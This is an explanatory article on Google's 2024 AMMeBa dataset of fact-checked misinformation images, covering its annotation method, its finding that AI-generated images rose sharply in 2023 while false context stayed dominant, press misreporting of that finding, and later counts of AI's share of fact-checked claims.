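# AMMeBa: Google's 2024 study of image misinformation and the rise of AI-generated images

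## How the study collected and labelled fact-checked images

AMMeBa, short for Annotated Misinformation, Media-Based, is a public dataset about the images, and to a lesser degree the video and audio, that accompany false claims online. It draws on fact checks, which are articles in which an organisation such as Snopes or Full Fact assesses a specific claim. Over two years, human raters went through about 136,000 of these articles and recorded whether the claim depended on an image, what sort of image it was and how it misled. Dufour, Pathak and colleagues (2024) presented the results and released the data in *AMMEBA*, a preprint from May of that year.

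Seven of the eleven authors worked at Google. The other four came from Factly, an Indian fact-checking company; Full Fact, a British charity; Maldita.es, a Spanish fact-checking organisation; and the Reporters' Lab at Duke University in the United States, which tracks fact checkers around the world. The US government paid for part of the research. Of the fact checks in the study, 5,441 came from Full Fact's website and 4,535 from Factly's.

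There was much more worry about faked pictures than data on how common they were. Researchers had plenty of datasets, but most served other purposes. LIAR and FEVER, two collections for testing automated fact-checking, contain claims as text. Several large sets of AI-generated images existed, but their makers had usually generated the images themselves or taken them from the chat channels of a single image generator, so the images weren't connected to false claims. COSMOS, a dataset for studying misleading captions, contains artificial mismatches between pictures and text, which lack the care a real hoaxer takes in choosing a picture. Reis and colleagues had gathered fact-checked images from public WhatsApp groups before elections in Brazil and India, but did not label how each image deceived. Brennen and colleagues had labelled misinformation in detail, but only about COVID-19. According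 to Dufour and colleagues, researchers still lacked a large sample that covered many topics and years and had detailed labels for the images. They use "misinformation" for both honest mistakes and deliberate lies, because they collected no data on intent.

### ClaimReview and the sample

ClaimReview is markup, a short piece of code that fact checkers add to a web page so that computer programs can recognise it as a fact check and read the claim and the verdict. Lim (2019), in *A better ClaimReview to grow a global fact-check database*, traces it to a 2015 conversation between Google staff and Glenn Kessler, then the fact checker of *The Washington Post*, who wanted search results to highlight fact checks. Justin Kosslyn of Google, Bill Adair of the Duke Reporters' Lab and Dan Brickley of Schema.org, which maintains shared formats for data on web pages, worked out the tags. The format came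 into use in March 2016.

A ClaimReview entry records the claim, the person who made it, the date, a link to the article and the verdict. In *What exactly is the Fact-Check Insights dataset?*, Ryan (2024) gives the example of an October 2018 Instagram post in which Taylor Swift wrote that the politician Marsha Blackburn had voted against renewing the Violence Against Women Act. PolitiFact rated the claim "Mostly True". Other organisations use their own scales, or a phrase such as "No evidence". ClaimReview has no field for the role an image played in a claim. A sister format, MediaReview, lets fact checkers record whether an image or video was altered, but Dufour and colleagues used ClaimReview to select their sample and had raters add the missing information about images.

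In a 2023 survey by the International Fact-Checking Network, 60% of fact checkers used ClaimReview markup. Google (2025) announced in June 2025 that it would phase out the display of ClaimReview on its search pages, which it described as little used, but leave other uses of the markup unaffected. By then, fact checkers had tagged more than 250,000 articles, according to Poynter (2025). Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a co-author of AMMeBa, told Poynter that fact checks now risked being "just another result".

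The AMMeBa sample consists of English-language fact checks from 166 websites. By comparison, *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects working in 70 languages in June 2026. Snopes (15,751 fact checks) and PolitiFact (14,241) together supplied more than a fifth of the sample, and the ten largest sites supplied 58%. The oldest articles date from the mid-1990s, but most are from after 2016, because fact checkers could tag earlier work only in retrospect.

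Raters annotated 135,862 fact checks from 11 November 2021 to 18 November 2023. The team dropped 24 of them because it had thrown out the original annotations and the articles had gone offline by the time raters returned to them. The paper analyses the remaining 135,838.

Each fact check had to cover a single claim, so raters excluded round-ups of several. They also excluded articles in languages other than English, pages that would not load, and fact checks that did not find the claim false or misleading. Their instructions were to lean towards excluding fact checks with a verdict of "possibly true" or "unclear".

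### One claim, four stages

One claim in the dataset is that a picture shows the "Tower One Hotel" in Nakuru, Kenya. The building is really the Marina Bay Sands resort in Singapore.

In Stage 1, a rater opened each fact check and decided whether the claim was media-based, meaning that without its image, video or audio it would become incoherent, lose much of its force, lose its evidence or disappear. A caption about a splendid hotel in Nakuru qualifies because it would lose its evidence without the picture. A decorative photograph beside a claim does not make it media-based. The judgement is partly subjective, and the team reached a common standard through several rounds of trial labelling.

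The rater then recorded the medium as image, video, audio, or several items at once, counting a video with a blank screen as audio. The rater also checked whether the fact check linked to the original post, either live or archived. Only claims with a working link to the original image received detailed labelling. The team did not use the copies in fact-check articles because fact checkers often mark them as fake.

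Claims with a single image went straight to Stage 2, where raters answered dozens of questions about the image. Claims with several media items first went through Stage 1M, where raters identified the images one at a time until they had identified them all. Each image then went to Stage 2M for the same detailed questions, with the claim's other images shown alongside. For many of the questions, raters could answer that a feature was present in the main image, in one of the other images, or in none. The second option was for fact checks that mention a doctored image without specifying which one.

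| Stage | Rater's task | Items labelled | Annotations kept | Mean annotations per item | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decide whether the claim relies on media, and which kind | 135,838 claims | 249,293 | 1.8 | Nov 2021 – Oct 2023 |
| 1M | List the items when there are several | 5,112 claims | 37,539 | 7.3 | Jun – Nov 2023 |
| 2 | Label a single image in detail | 32,320 claim-image pairs | 83,756 | 2.6 | Feb – Nov 2023 |
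| 2M | Label each image from a claim with several items | 14,282 claim-image pairs | 27,240 | 1.9 | Aug – Nov 2023 |

The detailed labels therefore cover about 46,600 pairs of a claim and an image. Several pairs can share an image, since more than one organisation may check the same picture. The team merged these repeats for most of its charts and also used them to build the Hype Index, a measure of fact checkers' attention.

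In the paper, "replication" means the mean number of annotations per item. It was high in Stage 1M because each image on the list required another pass. In Stage 1, only 46.3% of claims received more than one annotation, and the claims with the most annotations had been chosen at random for quality control. Repeat annotation was more common in the stages with more complex labels, with 84.9% of items in Stage 2 and 68.2% in Stage 2M receiving at least two annotations.

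The team collected 337,723 annotations in Stage 1 and discarded 88,430 of them, more than a quarter, for reasons that included changes to the instructions and inaccurate raters. It also discarded 9,213 of the 46,752 annotations from Stage 1M. It discarded far fewer of the detailed image labels, only 69 in Stage 2 and 21 in Stage 2M.

### The raters and their rule

Eighty-three people labelled the images, working in one group in India and another in the United States. The team preferentially assigned fact checks from either country to the group there, which was more likely to know the politicians and running jokes involved, and assigned the rest at random. It chose careful training over a large workforce. On average, raters stayed for 147 days and produced 5,971 annotations each, including those the team later discarded.

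Raters had to treat the fact check as the source of truth and keep their own opinions out of the data, even if they suspected that a photograph was genuine or that a claim was fairer than the article allowed. Likewise, they did not record an image as AI-generated unless the fact check mentioned it, even if the image looked like it was. They relied on their own observations only for objective matters and for categories that the study had invented, which no fact check could be expected to mention. When two fact checks disagreed about a claim, or two raters disagreed about a label, the study kept the disagreement in the dataset.

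Requiring the 83 raters to rely on the fact checks kept their own political opinions out of the labels, which matters because many of the claims are partisan. It also means that the labels record what fact checkers reported about the images and leave out anything the fact checkers missed.

### What kind of image it is

Raters gave each image two separate sets of labels. One concerns its form, which affects how well verification tools work on it.

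A basic image looks like a photograph of one coherent scene, though it may have a small watermark. Examples include a plain holiday photo, a single painting and a realistic AI-generated picture. All other images are complex, including charts, collages and pictures with added captions. One example in the paper is a graphic containing the claims that cannabis oil and vitamin B17 destroy cancer cells and that the US Food and Drug Administration has banned both.

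Screenshots are complex images too, but raters recorded them separately. An image counted as a screenshot only if it included unmistakable parts of a screen interface, such as the frame of a Facebook post. Raters distinguished screenshots of social media, screenshots of anything else, and social media screenshots that the fact check called fake, for instance because they came from an online generator.

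The remaining label, "Analog Gap", is for a photo of a screen, such as a monitor or television, that shows the material relevant to the claim. It can apply alongside any of the other labels. One image in the dataset is a screenshot of a Facebook post that contains a photo of a screen. Dufour and colleagues compare the layers that build up through resharing to sediment.

### How the image misleads

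The other set of labels, the manipulation type, describes how an image supports the false claim. "Manipulation" here includes presenting an unaltered picture with a false caption. Smoothing someone's skin in a portrait counts only if it bears on the claim. An image can belong to more than one of the four main categories.

Content manipulation is what most people think of as a fake. Someone has altered the pixels or synthesised the whole image, the result is supposed to look native to the picture, and the change matters to the claim. Crude attempts qualify. Raters chose among four subtypes:

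- General manipulation, the ordinary Photoshop job, such as a shark added to a flooded subway.
- Manipulated text, where the lettering on an object in the scene is new. In one example an aeroplane no longer bears the words "Singapore Airlines".
- Manipulated chyron, a fabricated caption bar of the kind that runs along the bottom of television news. Viewers can tell that the words lie over the picture, but they expect that of a broadcast.
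- AI image, where a generative model produced all or part of the picture, as with the Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket that spread in March 2023.

In a context manipulation, the image comes with a false claim about what, where, when or whom it shows. The subtypes cover false dates, false locations, false identities (a figurine of a chickadee presented as the world's smallest bird) and false circumstances (a celebration presented as a riot). An "atypical" subtype covers omitted context and false statements about an image's creator, such as fan art passed off as a still from a film. An image can fit more than one subtype, and the Nakuru hotel example seems to fit both location and identity.

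About 40% of context manipulations fit none of these subtypes. The paper's explanation for this is not quite consistent, because it puts misattributed creators under "atypical" but later gives them as an example of what the subtypes fail to capture. The broad category is therefore safer to use than its subtypes.

Raters also noted whether the false context was written on the image itself, so that anyone who reshares the image passes it on too. The paper calls such images self-contextualising. One example is a picture of a temple in West Bengal with added text presenting it as the design for the Ram Mandir, a temple then under construction elsewhere in India.

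The false claim in a text-based image appears in superimposed words, and any other visual content is irrelevant. The cancer graphic meets this definition, so it is text-based in method as well as complex in form.

The team added the fourth category, fake official documents, only after seeing how many there were. These images copy the logos, letterhead or layout of a government, company or newspaper; "vaccine exemption cards" from the pandemic are typical. The study classes fabricated posts from an official's social media account as screenshots instead, because a reader could check the real account.

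The paper assigns satire that is reshared as news primarily to context manipulation, even if the image itself was edited. Suppose that someone edits a photograph as a joke and posts it on a plainly satirical page, and a stranger then shares it as news. The joke became misinformation because it lost its original setting. Dufour and colleagues designed the categories around the evidence that would settle a case, and here a fact checker can settle it by finding the original satirical post, without analysing pixels. The same reasoning would apply to an AI-generated joke shared as news. Since categories can overlap, the rule as written does not settle whether such a picture would also receive the AI label.

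One image that was harder to label is a portrait of the American judge Janice Rogers Brown, with text saying that Republicans nominated the first Black woman to the Supreme Court and that Joe Biden blocked her. Brown was considered for that court but never nominated. The claim would be false beside any picture, which suggests a text-based image, but Dufour and colleagues count it as a self-contextualising context manipulation because the text implies that the woman shown was a nominee. They accept that this generous reading may inflate the self-contextualising group.

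### What the data release contains

Google published the data on Kaggle, a site for sharing datasets. Hugging Face's *AMMeBa* page hosts a copy under a licence that permits reuse with credit. It lists six spreadsheet files totalling about 190 megabytes: one for each of the four stages, one for the fact checks and one for the images. The files include the annotations that the team rejected, marked as invalid.

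The dataset does not include the pictures. For each image, the preview on Hugging Face shows a web address, dimensions, the number of faces, whether text is present, and several hashes (short codes computed from the image that help to find copies). The file of fact checks gives only an address, a date and a title for each entry. It needs filtering before use, because its first rows include two comment forms from Africa Check's website and an article confirming that Coca-Cola had got a statistic right. The file seems to list every page that went to the raters, whether or not it concerned a false claim.

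Anyone who wants the images or the wording of the claims has to fetch them separately. *MMMMM* (2026), a paper on misinformation in several languages, joined the Stage 2 labels to the two descriptive files and downloaded each image from its original address. It then took the claims from a Google fact-check database and the articles from the publishers' websites.

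## What the study found about AI-generated images, and how it was reported

AI-generated images were almost absent from fact checks until early 2023. By the time data collection ended that November, they were nearly as common as ordinary photo edits. The most common way to mislead with an image was still to misrepresent what it showed. Some press coverage got this wrong, mainly by mistaking which images a percentage referred to.

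Most of the results are line charts. To get one point on a line, Dufour and colleagues took all the fact checks from a 120-day window and calculated what percentage fell into a category. They then slid the window along and did it again. If 1,600 of the 2,000 fact checks in a window concerned claims that relied on media, the line would be at 80%. The long window smooths out quiet weeks and viral ones, but it also makes an overnight change look like a four-month slope. For most charts the team left out windows with fewer than 100 examples, which is why some lines for rarer categories start late. The dates are those of the fact checks, and the claims may be older.

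### Media, images and video

About 80% of the false claims relied on an image, video or audio. Dufour and colleagues had expected this share to grow as media became more common online, but it stayed roughly level from at least 2019. It had declined for the two years before that, and they could only guess why. One possible explanation for the high share is that Facebook pays fact checkers to review posts on its platform, which may have drawn them away from written claims. Mantzarlis (2024), in *Personalized persuasion, fact-checking on Threads and so much impersonation*, doubted that this fully explained it, because the pattern is older than Facebook's programme.

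Images were the most common medium until video overtook them in 2022. Video came to appear in more than 60% of the claims that relied on media. The share of claims with images fell, but the number of image-based claims did not slow to a comparable degree, which suggests to Dufour and colleagues that fact checkers put much of their added capacity into video. Claims that combined several media items became slightly less common. Those with at least one image had three images on average, and about 85% of those with a video also had an image, probably to point out a particular moment in the video.

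Complex images outnumbered basic ones throughout, and about 80% of all the images had text on them. Resharing probably explains some of this, because people annotate pictures or take screenshots of them as they pass them on. Screenshots of social media posts were especially common, even though most platforms have a share button. Screenshots are useful to hoaxers because they remain after the author edits the post or the platform removes it. Some screenshots showed real news articles with errors that the publisher had since corrected.

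Photos of screens stayed below 5% of images and became rarer. Fake official documents stayed below 10% but became more common, with spikes after the arrival of COVID-19 tests and vaccines. Otherwise, major events seem to have had little effect on the mix of media types. The number of fact checks grew fastest in 2020, between the first recorded US case of COVID-19 and the first vaccinations, but the kinds of media in them hardly changed. According to Dufour and colleagues, AI-generated misinformation had yet to dominate any event, though commentators had often speculated that some recent event would be the first.

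### False context stayed in the lead

Context manipulations were the largest group of manipulated images at every point with enough data. Text-based images came next. Content manipulations, which include Photoshopped and AI-generated images, were the smallest of the three main groups.

This order matches the effort involved, since anyone can put a false caption on an untouched photograph, while a content manipulation takes editing software or an image generator. To the team's surprise, more than half of the context manipulations were self-contextualising, meaning that the false account was written on the image.

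The study did not measure how persuasive each method was. Dufour and colleagues take the lasting popularity of context manipulations as a sign that they work. That may well be right, but people could also keep using false captions because they are easy to make.

### The rise of AI-generated images

The study's main finding about AI covers only content manipulations. Until early 2023, AI-generated images were a "minute proportion" of these, despite years of press coverage about deepfakes. Most manipulations were photo edits or altered text. AI-generated images then increased quickly, becoming far more common than fabricated news captions and, by the end of the study, nearly as common as photo edits and altered text.

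AI's share of manipulated images depends heavily on which images are counted. Suppose, for illustration, that fact checkers find 1,000 manipulated images, of which 200 are content manipulations, and that 60 of those 200 are AI-generated. AI then accounts for 30% of content manipulations but 6% of all manipulated images. A headline that put AI at 30% of "fake images" would be accurate for readers who take "fake" to mean doctored, but five times too high for readers who also count real photographs with false captions.

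These numbers are invented, because the paper's text gives no exact percentages for the two charts involved. But its rankings allow a rough upper limit on the share of manipulated images that were AI-generated. Content manipulations were the smallest of three groups, so if the groups did not overlap, they would be less than a third of manipulated images. AI images were less common than either photo edits or altered text, so they would be less than a third of content manipulations, or at most about 11% of all manipulated images. The groups do overlap, which raises this limit somewhat.

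Dufour and colleagues are themselves sometimes imprecise about the base. The caption of their AI chart gives it as content manipulations, but in discussing the chart they describe AI images as rising within "overall fact-checked image manipulations". In the conclusion they call AI images "a sizable fraction of all misinformation-associated images", without giving a number. They also date the rise to spring 2023 in their summary but to shortly before 2023 in their discussion of the chart. The 120-day window could explain this difference, since it can shift the apparent start of a trend by weeks or months.

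The share of claims that relied on images kept falling as video grew, even after AI images arrived. There were too few AI images to change that share much, so the trend doesn't show that they replaced other fakes. Suppose, again for illustration, that 400 of every 1,000 media-based claims relied on an image and 6% of those images were AI-generated. Removing all 24 AI cases would lower the share of image-based claims from 40% to 38.5%. A change that small would be hard to see on a chart where video was rising steeply.

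The share of basic images, which look like a photograph of a single scene, rose slightly in 2023. This fits the spread of AI images, because image generators of the time mostly produced pictures of this kind and were poor at imitating screenshots and memes.

### The Pope's jacket and the Hype Index

The best-known AI image of the period shows Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket. Pablo Xavier, a construction worker in Chicago, made it with the image generator Midjourney. "I just thought it was funny to see the Pope in a funny jacket," he said in an interview quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *The Ethics of Creating A.I.-Generated Images of Public Figures*. The picture first appeared as one of a set of four in a Reddit forum for Midjourney users, and went viral on 25 March 2023. Snopes called that March "something of a breakout month" for AI-generated deepfakes. Earlier that month, invented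 scenes of Donald Trump's arrest had spread across social media after he announced that he expected to be arrested.

Snopes and VERIFY, a fact-checking service, were among the many organisations that checked the jacket picture. In KING 5's *Image of Pope Francis in a white puffer coat*, VERIFY traced the picture to Reddit with a reverse image search and pointed out that the Pope's right hand was misshapen. It also noted that the Associated Press, which regularly publishes photographs of his appearances, had none publicly available from the day of the Reddit post.

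The Hype Index measures this sort of repetition as the mean number of fact checks per image, which Dufour and colleagues calculated over time for each type of content manipulation. If nine images in a window have one fact check each and a tenth has eleven, the index is 2, so one viral picture can raise the index substantially. The effect is greater here because the team lowered the minimum for this chart from 100 data points to 10 in order to bring out the spike.

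For AI images, the index rose sharply in early 2023, then quickly fell to about the level of ordinary photo edits. AI images in general attracted more repeat checks than other content manipulations did, so the picture of the Pope's jacket was not the only cause of the spike. Dufour and colleagues interpret the spike as a sign that fact checkers thought the public especially needed to hear about AI images. They think the fall probably reflects fact checkers and internet users getting used to the pictures.

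Photo edits also had a smaller bump, slightly later. Perhaps the excitement about AI made fact checkers more interested in doctored pictures generally. Raters may also have classified some AI-generated pictures as ordinary edits because the fact checks did not mention AI.

### How much of the rise was attention?

Dufour and colleagues give two likely causes for the rise in AI images. More were circulating, because image generators had become better known and easier to get, and fact checkers were paying them more attention.

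Before calculating the shares, the team merged duplicate images, matching them by visual content and by any text. Otherwise, attention to a few AI-generated pictures could have inflated the AI share through repeat fact checks. With duplicates merged, ten fact checks of the picture of the Pope's jacket added no more to the AI share than one would have.

Merging duplicates does not correct for changes in what fact checkers choose to check. An editor who would have ignored a silly synthetic picture in 2021 might have assigned it to a reporter in April 2023, when AI was getting a lot of attention. Each such decision adds a new image to the AI total. Fact checkers may also have become more likely to say that an image was AI-generated, and raters could apply the label only when fact checkers said so.

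The timing is some evidence that fact checkers' attention was not the only cause of the rise in the AI share. Repeat coverage of AI images had died down by the end of the study, yet they were still nearly as common as photo edits. If the rise had come only from fact checkers' temporary interest, the share should have dropped as that interest faded. But the Hype Index, which measures how many fact checks each image receives, could have fallen simply because fact checkers had more AI images to divide among themselves, even if they were just as keen to find new ones. Growth in the number of AI images in circulation probably explains much of the rise, but the data are not enough to determine how much.

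### How the press reported it

Mantzarlis was the first to draw attention to the paper, in his newsletter *Faked Up* on 22 May 2024. He told readers that he used to work with several of the authors, and they thank him in the paper as a collaborator at Google. In three short paragraphs, he reported the 80% figure and wrote that AI disinformation had "shot up" since ChatGPT and similar tools appeared, but he did not compare AI images with other kinds.

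The technology news site 404 Media found the paper through the newsletter. In its article *Google Researchers Say AI Now Leading Disinformation Vector*, Emanuel Maiberg incorrectly wrote that the researchers had found that "most image-based disinformation is now AI-generated". In the abstract on Google's research site, Dufour and colleagues wrote that "simple context manipulations are the dominant form" of media-based misinformation online.

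The mistake seems to have come from misreading a chart, judging by a longer excerpt from the article in beSpacific's *Google Researchers Say AI Now Leading Disinformation Vector*. Maiberg wrote that "the most telling chart" was the one plotting the "prevalence of content manipulation types as a function of overall content manipulations", and he explained it as showing the different types of image-based disinformation. But the chart covers only images that someone had altered or synthesised. It leaves out real photographs with false captions, which were the largest group, and text-based images.

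Even on that chart, AI images were not a majority and were still behind photo edits and altered text. The headline went further than the article's opening by calling AI the leading vector for disinformation of any kind, although the study had not examined how videos or audio clips were made. "Disinformation" also implies an intent to deceive, and the team had collected no data on intent.

The claim spread quickly among people who follow the news business. By 28 May, the librarian Gary Price had reposted the opening of the article in *Google Researchers Say AI Now Leading Disinformation Vector* (Price, 2024), and the next day Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2024) quoted the sentence with "most" in it. On the page for its podcast episode *Google Somehow Got Even More Shit*, 404 Media more cautiously describes AI as "a leading disinformation vector", which is easier to defend because it is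 vaguer.

Other outlets reported the study better. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking organisation, published 5,310 of the fact checks in the study. Its article *AI-Generated Fake Images Nearly As Common As Text-Altered Ones* compared AI images with edited ones, as the chart does, and added that real images with false claims about their context continued to spread. BOOM also quoted the researchers' warning that the balance between content and context manipulations might have changed since their data ended.

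Business Insider India's *Fake AI images now contributing to misinformation spread* (2024), which credited NBC News, was clearer still, reporting that misrepresenting real images remained the most common method. Its opening claim that AI images were "spreading at an alarming rate" was less well supported, because Dufour and colleagues counted images that fact checkers had examined and did not measure how widely any of them spread.

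The French-language Canadian site Pieuvre (2024) reported on 2 June that AI fakes had become as common as images manipulated by humans. This omitted the word "nearly" and replaced a comparison with two separate categories, photo edits and altered text, with a comparison with all human manipulation. Pieuvre also did not mention false captions, so its readers could easily have concluded that AI was behind about half of all misleading images.

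## What counts of fact checks can show, and what later counts found

AMMeBa includes a false image only if a fact checker noticed it, chose to write about it, and published the article in English with ClaimReview markup. The article also needed a link to the original post that still worked when a rater opened it. Even then, raters recorded an image as AI-generated only if the article said so. Images drop out at each of these steps, and the AI share is wrong if AI images drop out more or less often than other images.

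Counts made since the study ended put AI at anywhere between 13% and 31%, but these are percentages of different things.

### From false image to data point

Nobody knows how many false images fact checkers never see. There is a hint in data from Community Notes, a system on the social network X in which users write corrections to misleading posts and rate each other's corrections. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) collected notes about images and videos, and found that AI-generated images got their first note after a median of 11.7 hours, compared with 9.4 hours for real images with false captions. If professional fact checkers are also slower to notice AI images, they will miss some altogether, and their counts would understate the AI share.

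Fact checkers can't check everything they notice, and their choices could bias the AI share in either direction. They have good reason to prefer claims that many people have seen. Chrysidis and colleagues called a post viral if its reposts, likes and replies put it in the top 1% for the month. On average, AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common among viral image posts as among all image posts in their data, and the figure for videos was 1.25. A fact checker who started with the most viral posts would therefore find a higher share of AI-generated content than one who picked posts at random.

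Many AI-generated images make no checkable claim. Dufour and colleagues give the example of "Shrimp Jesus", an AI-generated picture that went viral in 2024. They also cite a survey by DiResta and Goldstein of more than a hundred Facebook pages that posted AI-generated images. The pages had large followings, and the comments suggested that many users did not realise the pictures were synthetic. Pictures like these mostly stay out of the data even when they fool people, because fact checkers have no claim to rate as false. The data therefore undercount AI misinformation only if such pictures are considered misinformation.

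The bias is clearer when a fact checker writes about an AI-generated image without identifying it as one. Dufour and colleagues noticed several images that showed typical signs of AI generation, although the fact checks did not mention it. Their raters had to leave the AI label off these images, which can only lower the share of images counted as AI-generated. Fact checkers can also mistake a real photograph for an AI-generated one, but the paper reports no such cases.

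Fact-checkers are also often unsure whether AI was involved. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) examined 112 Full Fact articles involving possible AI content, published between January 2025 and March 2026. Only 33 stated unequivocally that AI was involved, and another 13 said that it was "almost certainly" involved or used similar words. The rest called it very likely, likely or possible, or did not assess the likelihood. The number of AI cases in this collection is therefore 33, 46 or 112, depending on how much certainty the count requires.

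This bias can also change over time. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues point out that obvious faults such as misshapen limbs have become less frequent in AI-generated images. Fact checkers may therefore be missing more of these images.

AMMeBa used only English articles. Dufour and colleagues expected other languages to show different trends and did not generalise beyond English. *Multilingual MultiModal Misinformation* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. It sorted misleading image posts from X in seven languages and found that Portuguese posts were unusually likely to use an image only as decoration, while Japanese posts leaned towards bad science, including many bogus earthquake predictions. Language clearly affects how people mislead with images, but it is still unknown whether using only English articles raised or lowered AMMeBa's AI share.

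### Dead links

AMMeBa's raters returned to the same claims at different stages, so Dufour and colleagues could see how many links to the original posts had stopped working in between. Links were lost fastest just after the fact check came out, then more slowly, before the rate gradually rose again. The team expected the most harmful posts to disappear first, since platforms try to remove them. During the study, 633 fact checks also became inaccessible.

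*VERITAS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) shows how large such losses can be. The team built a test for automated fact-checking systems from about 398,000 ClaimReview entries. Only 13.3% of the entries gave the address of the original post, so the team used a language model to search the fact-check articles for the rest. Software then tried to download the posts, but it recovered no usable post for 105,000 fact checks, or 52.8% of those it processed at this step. These failures include long videos that the team skipped, as well as dead links. Fewer than 40% of the posts the team identified had an archived copy.

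Dead links would lower the AI share in these counts if platforms delete AI fakes more readily than real photographs with false captions. That seems plausible for the most harmful fakes, but none of these studies measured it.

The problem gets worse for anyone who reuses the data, because AMMeBa contains web addresses instead of pictures. Borenstein and colleagues started with 59,358 rows from AMMeBa and ended with 3,629 usable items. Some of the rows must have been repeat annotations, since Stage 2 covered only 32,320 claim-image pairs. Even of those pairs, only about 11% remained after downloading, filtering and removing duplicates. The remaining items date from March 2022 to October 2023. When the team compared its own labels with AMMeBa's, it had 590 manipulated images but only 21 that AMMeBa's raters had marked as AI, which is too few to say much about AI-generated images.

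### Does the method undercount AI?

404 Media argued that the study's method undercounts AI, although its own headline had exaggerated the study's findings about AI. Dufour and colleagues accept that fact checks may not represent misinformation as a whole, but argue that fact checkers are experienced and diligent, and select claims "at least somewhat in proportion to their impact or harm".

404 Media is surely right that fact checks undercount AI images, because fact checkers see a small part of what people post and do not always recognise AI. But they also miss a great many real photographs with false captions, so the measured AI share is too low only if they miss AI images at a higher rate. Unidentified AI images lower that share, while a preference for viral posts raises it, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

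The defence is hard to test, because AMMeBa doesn't measure harm or how many people saw an image, believed it or acted on it. When duplicates are merged, an image counts once in the main charts, however many people saw it. Weighting by reach could change the results considerably. In the data from X, AI accounted for about a sixth of the image posts with notes, but the virality figures imply that it accounted for roughly a quarter of the viral ones.

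Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues assessed what harm each of their 112 items could lead to, such as unrest, fraud or damage to someone's health. They judged that 46 had a substantive potential to contribute to such harm and that 66 had little or none. For 24 of those 66, the evidence showed that too few people believed the claim for it to have such effects. Another 19 were about inconsequential topics.

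Researchers who mostly work at Full Fact judged most of the AI content in this collection fairly harmless. This fits poorly with the idea that fact checks closely follow harm. It doesn't refute that idea, since Dufour and colleagues claimed only a loose relationship and there is no matching assessment of Full Fact's other articles. But it is a reason not to treat a rise in the AI share as an equal rise in harm.

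### Counts since November 2023

The charity Full Fact, one of AMMeBa's sources, has since reported a large increase in AI content. In *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025), it said it had suspected AI in four of the fact checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025, though it warned that this was not a rigorous count. By October 2026, AI-generated false content made up nearly a quarter of everything it checked, according to *What’s the harm?* (2026).

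The 112 articles in the study with the University of Westminster average between seven and eight a month, far fewer than the 27 in October 2025. That month may have been exceptional, or the counts may have used different rules. The study relied mainly on a keyword search for terms such as "AI" and "artificial", and it describes the result as a snapshot. It also does not compare the 112 articles with Full Fact's total output, so it gives no proportion.

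The highest figure comes from ImageWhisperer's *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers fact checks from around the world. This figure deserves less weight than the others because ImageWhisperer describes its data only as a sample that "gives you an idea of what's out there".

| Source | What it counted | Period | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrysidis and colleagues | 66,135 pairs of an image post on X and a note | Jan 2021 – Jan 2026 | 16.3% |
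| Chrysidis and colleagues | 86,131 pairs of a video post on X and a note | Jan 2021 – Jan 2026 | 12.8% |
| Rothermel and colleagues | Claims checked by professional fact checkers, in many languages | Last quarter of 2025 | Over 25% |
| ImageWhisperer | 2,189 fact-checked claims | 1 Jan – 21 Apr 2026 | 31% |
| Full Fact | Everything that Full Fact checks | Reported Oct 2026 | Nearly a quarter |

Chrysidis and colleagues began with 1.8 million notes that described a post as misleading. They kept the notes with words such as "photo" or "footage" and retrieved the posts, except those that X or the user had removed. They then used keyword lists and Gemma 3, an AI model that can interpret images, to sort the posts into miscaptioned, edited and AI-generated. When the researchers checked a sample of 600 by hand, they agreed with the AI label for 91% of images and 87% of videos.

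Miscaptioned material was still far more common, at 60.2% of the images and 75.6% of the videos. AMMeBa's main ranking thus also holds on a single platform where volunteers do the checking. But the AI shares are averages over five years, and AI-generated material was rare in the first two. The researchers found 1,524 AI-generated images from 2023, 3,822 from 2024 and 5,520 from 2025, so the AI share of images at the end of the period was probably well above the 16.3% average.

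Like AMMeBa, *VERITAS* starts from ClaimReview. But Rothermel and colleagues included videos and many languages, and they replaced human raters with four language models that read each fact check and voted on whether the media was AI-generated. They found a steady rise in the AI share and a matching fall in the share of unaltered media. They call the figure of over 25% a share of claims, but it seems to come from a chart of media items, so the denominator is uncertain.

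For the public release described in *VERITAS*, Rothermel and colleagues selected 25,000 claims and allowed at most 80% to involve media, because Dufour and colleagues had found that proportion in AMMeBa. So if about 80% of the released claims involve media, that does not confirm AMMeBa's result.

Borenstein and colleagues' paper is the only one of these to apply the same categories to AMMeBa and to newer material, though it gives no overall percentage for AI-generated images. They used an AI model, Qwen3.5, to relabel the 3,629 items from AMMeBa and to label 26,979 image posts that had Community Notes. AI-generated images were rarer in the AMMeBa items, probably because those items are older. In the newer material, AI-generated images were about as common as forgeries such as fake documents, and more common than any kind of photo editing except altered text. Two of the researchers checked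 a sample of the model's labels and judged 79.3% of them correct.

Real images with a false time, place, identity or event were the largest group in the AMMeBa items, as in the original study. But in the Community Notes data, the largest group was "slanted", a category that AMMeBa does not have. It covers exaggeration, bad science and other biased uses of an image, and included more than 7,000 posts. Under AMMeBa's scheme, some of these posts would presumably have counted as context manipulations, and others might not have fitted any category.

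The Duke Reporters' Lab had earlier counted entries in MediaReview, ClaimReview's sister format, and found that 56% were labeled "Missing Context". Chrysidis and colleagues classed a similar share of images, 60.2%, as miscaptioned. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the categories and material were different, but misleading context was the most common problem in both counts.

### Why these percentages do not form a curve

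AI's "minute proportion" in early 2023 can't be directly compared with the quarter of claims in late 2025 or the 31% in early 2026. The early figure is a share of content manipulations only, while the later ones are shares of all fact-checked claims, or something close to that.

In the data from X, AI's share depends heavily on which images and videos are counted. AI accounts for 16.3% of the images with notes. Without the miscaptioned images, its share is 41%. That count includes only edited or AI-generated images, which is roughly the base of AMMeBa's AI chart. For videos, the same change raises AI's share from 12.8% to 58%.

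The counts also use different units. AMMeBa merged duplicate images, whereas Chrysidis and colleagues counted each pairing of a post with a note, so a post with three notes could count three times. AI-generated posts received slightly fewer notes each than miscaptioned ones, so counting each post once would probably raise the AI share a little. Full Fact counts its own articles, including those about claims with no picture.

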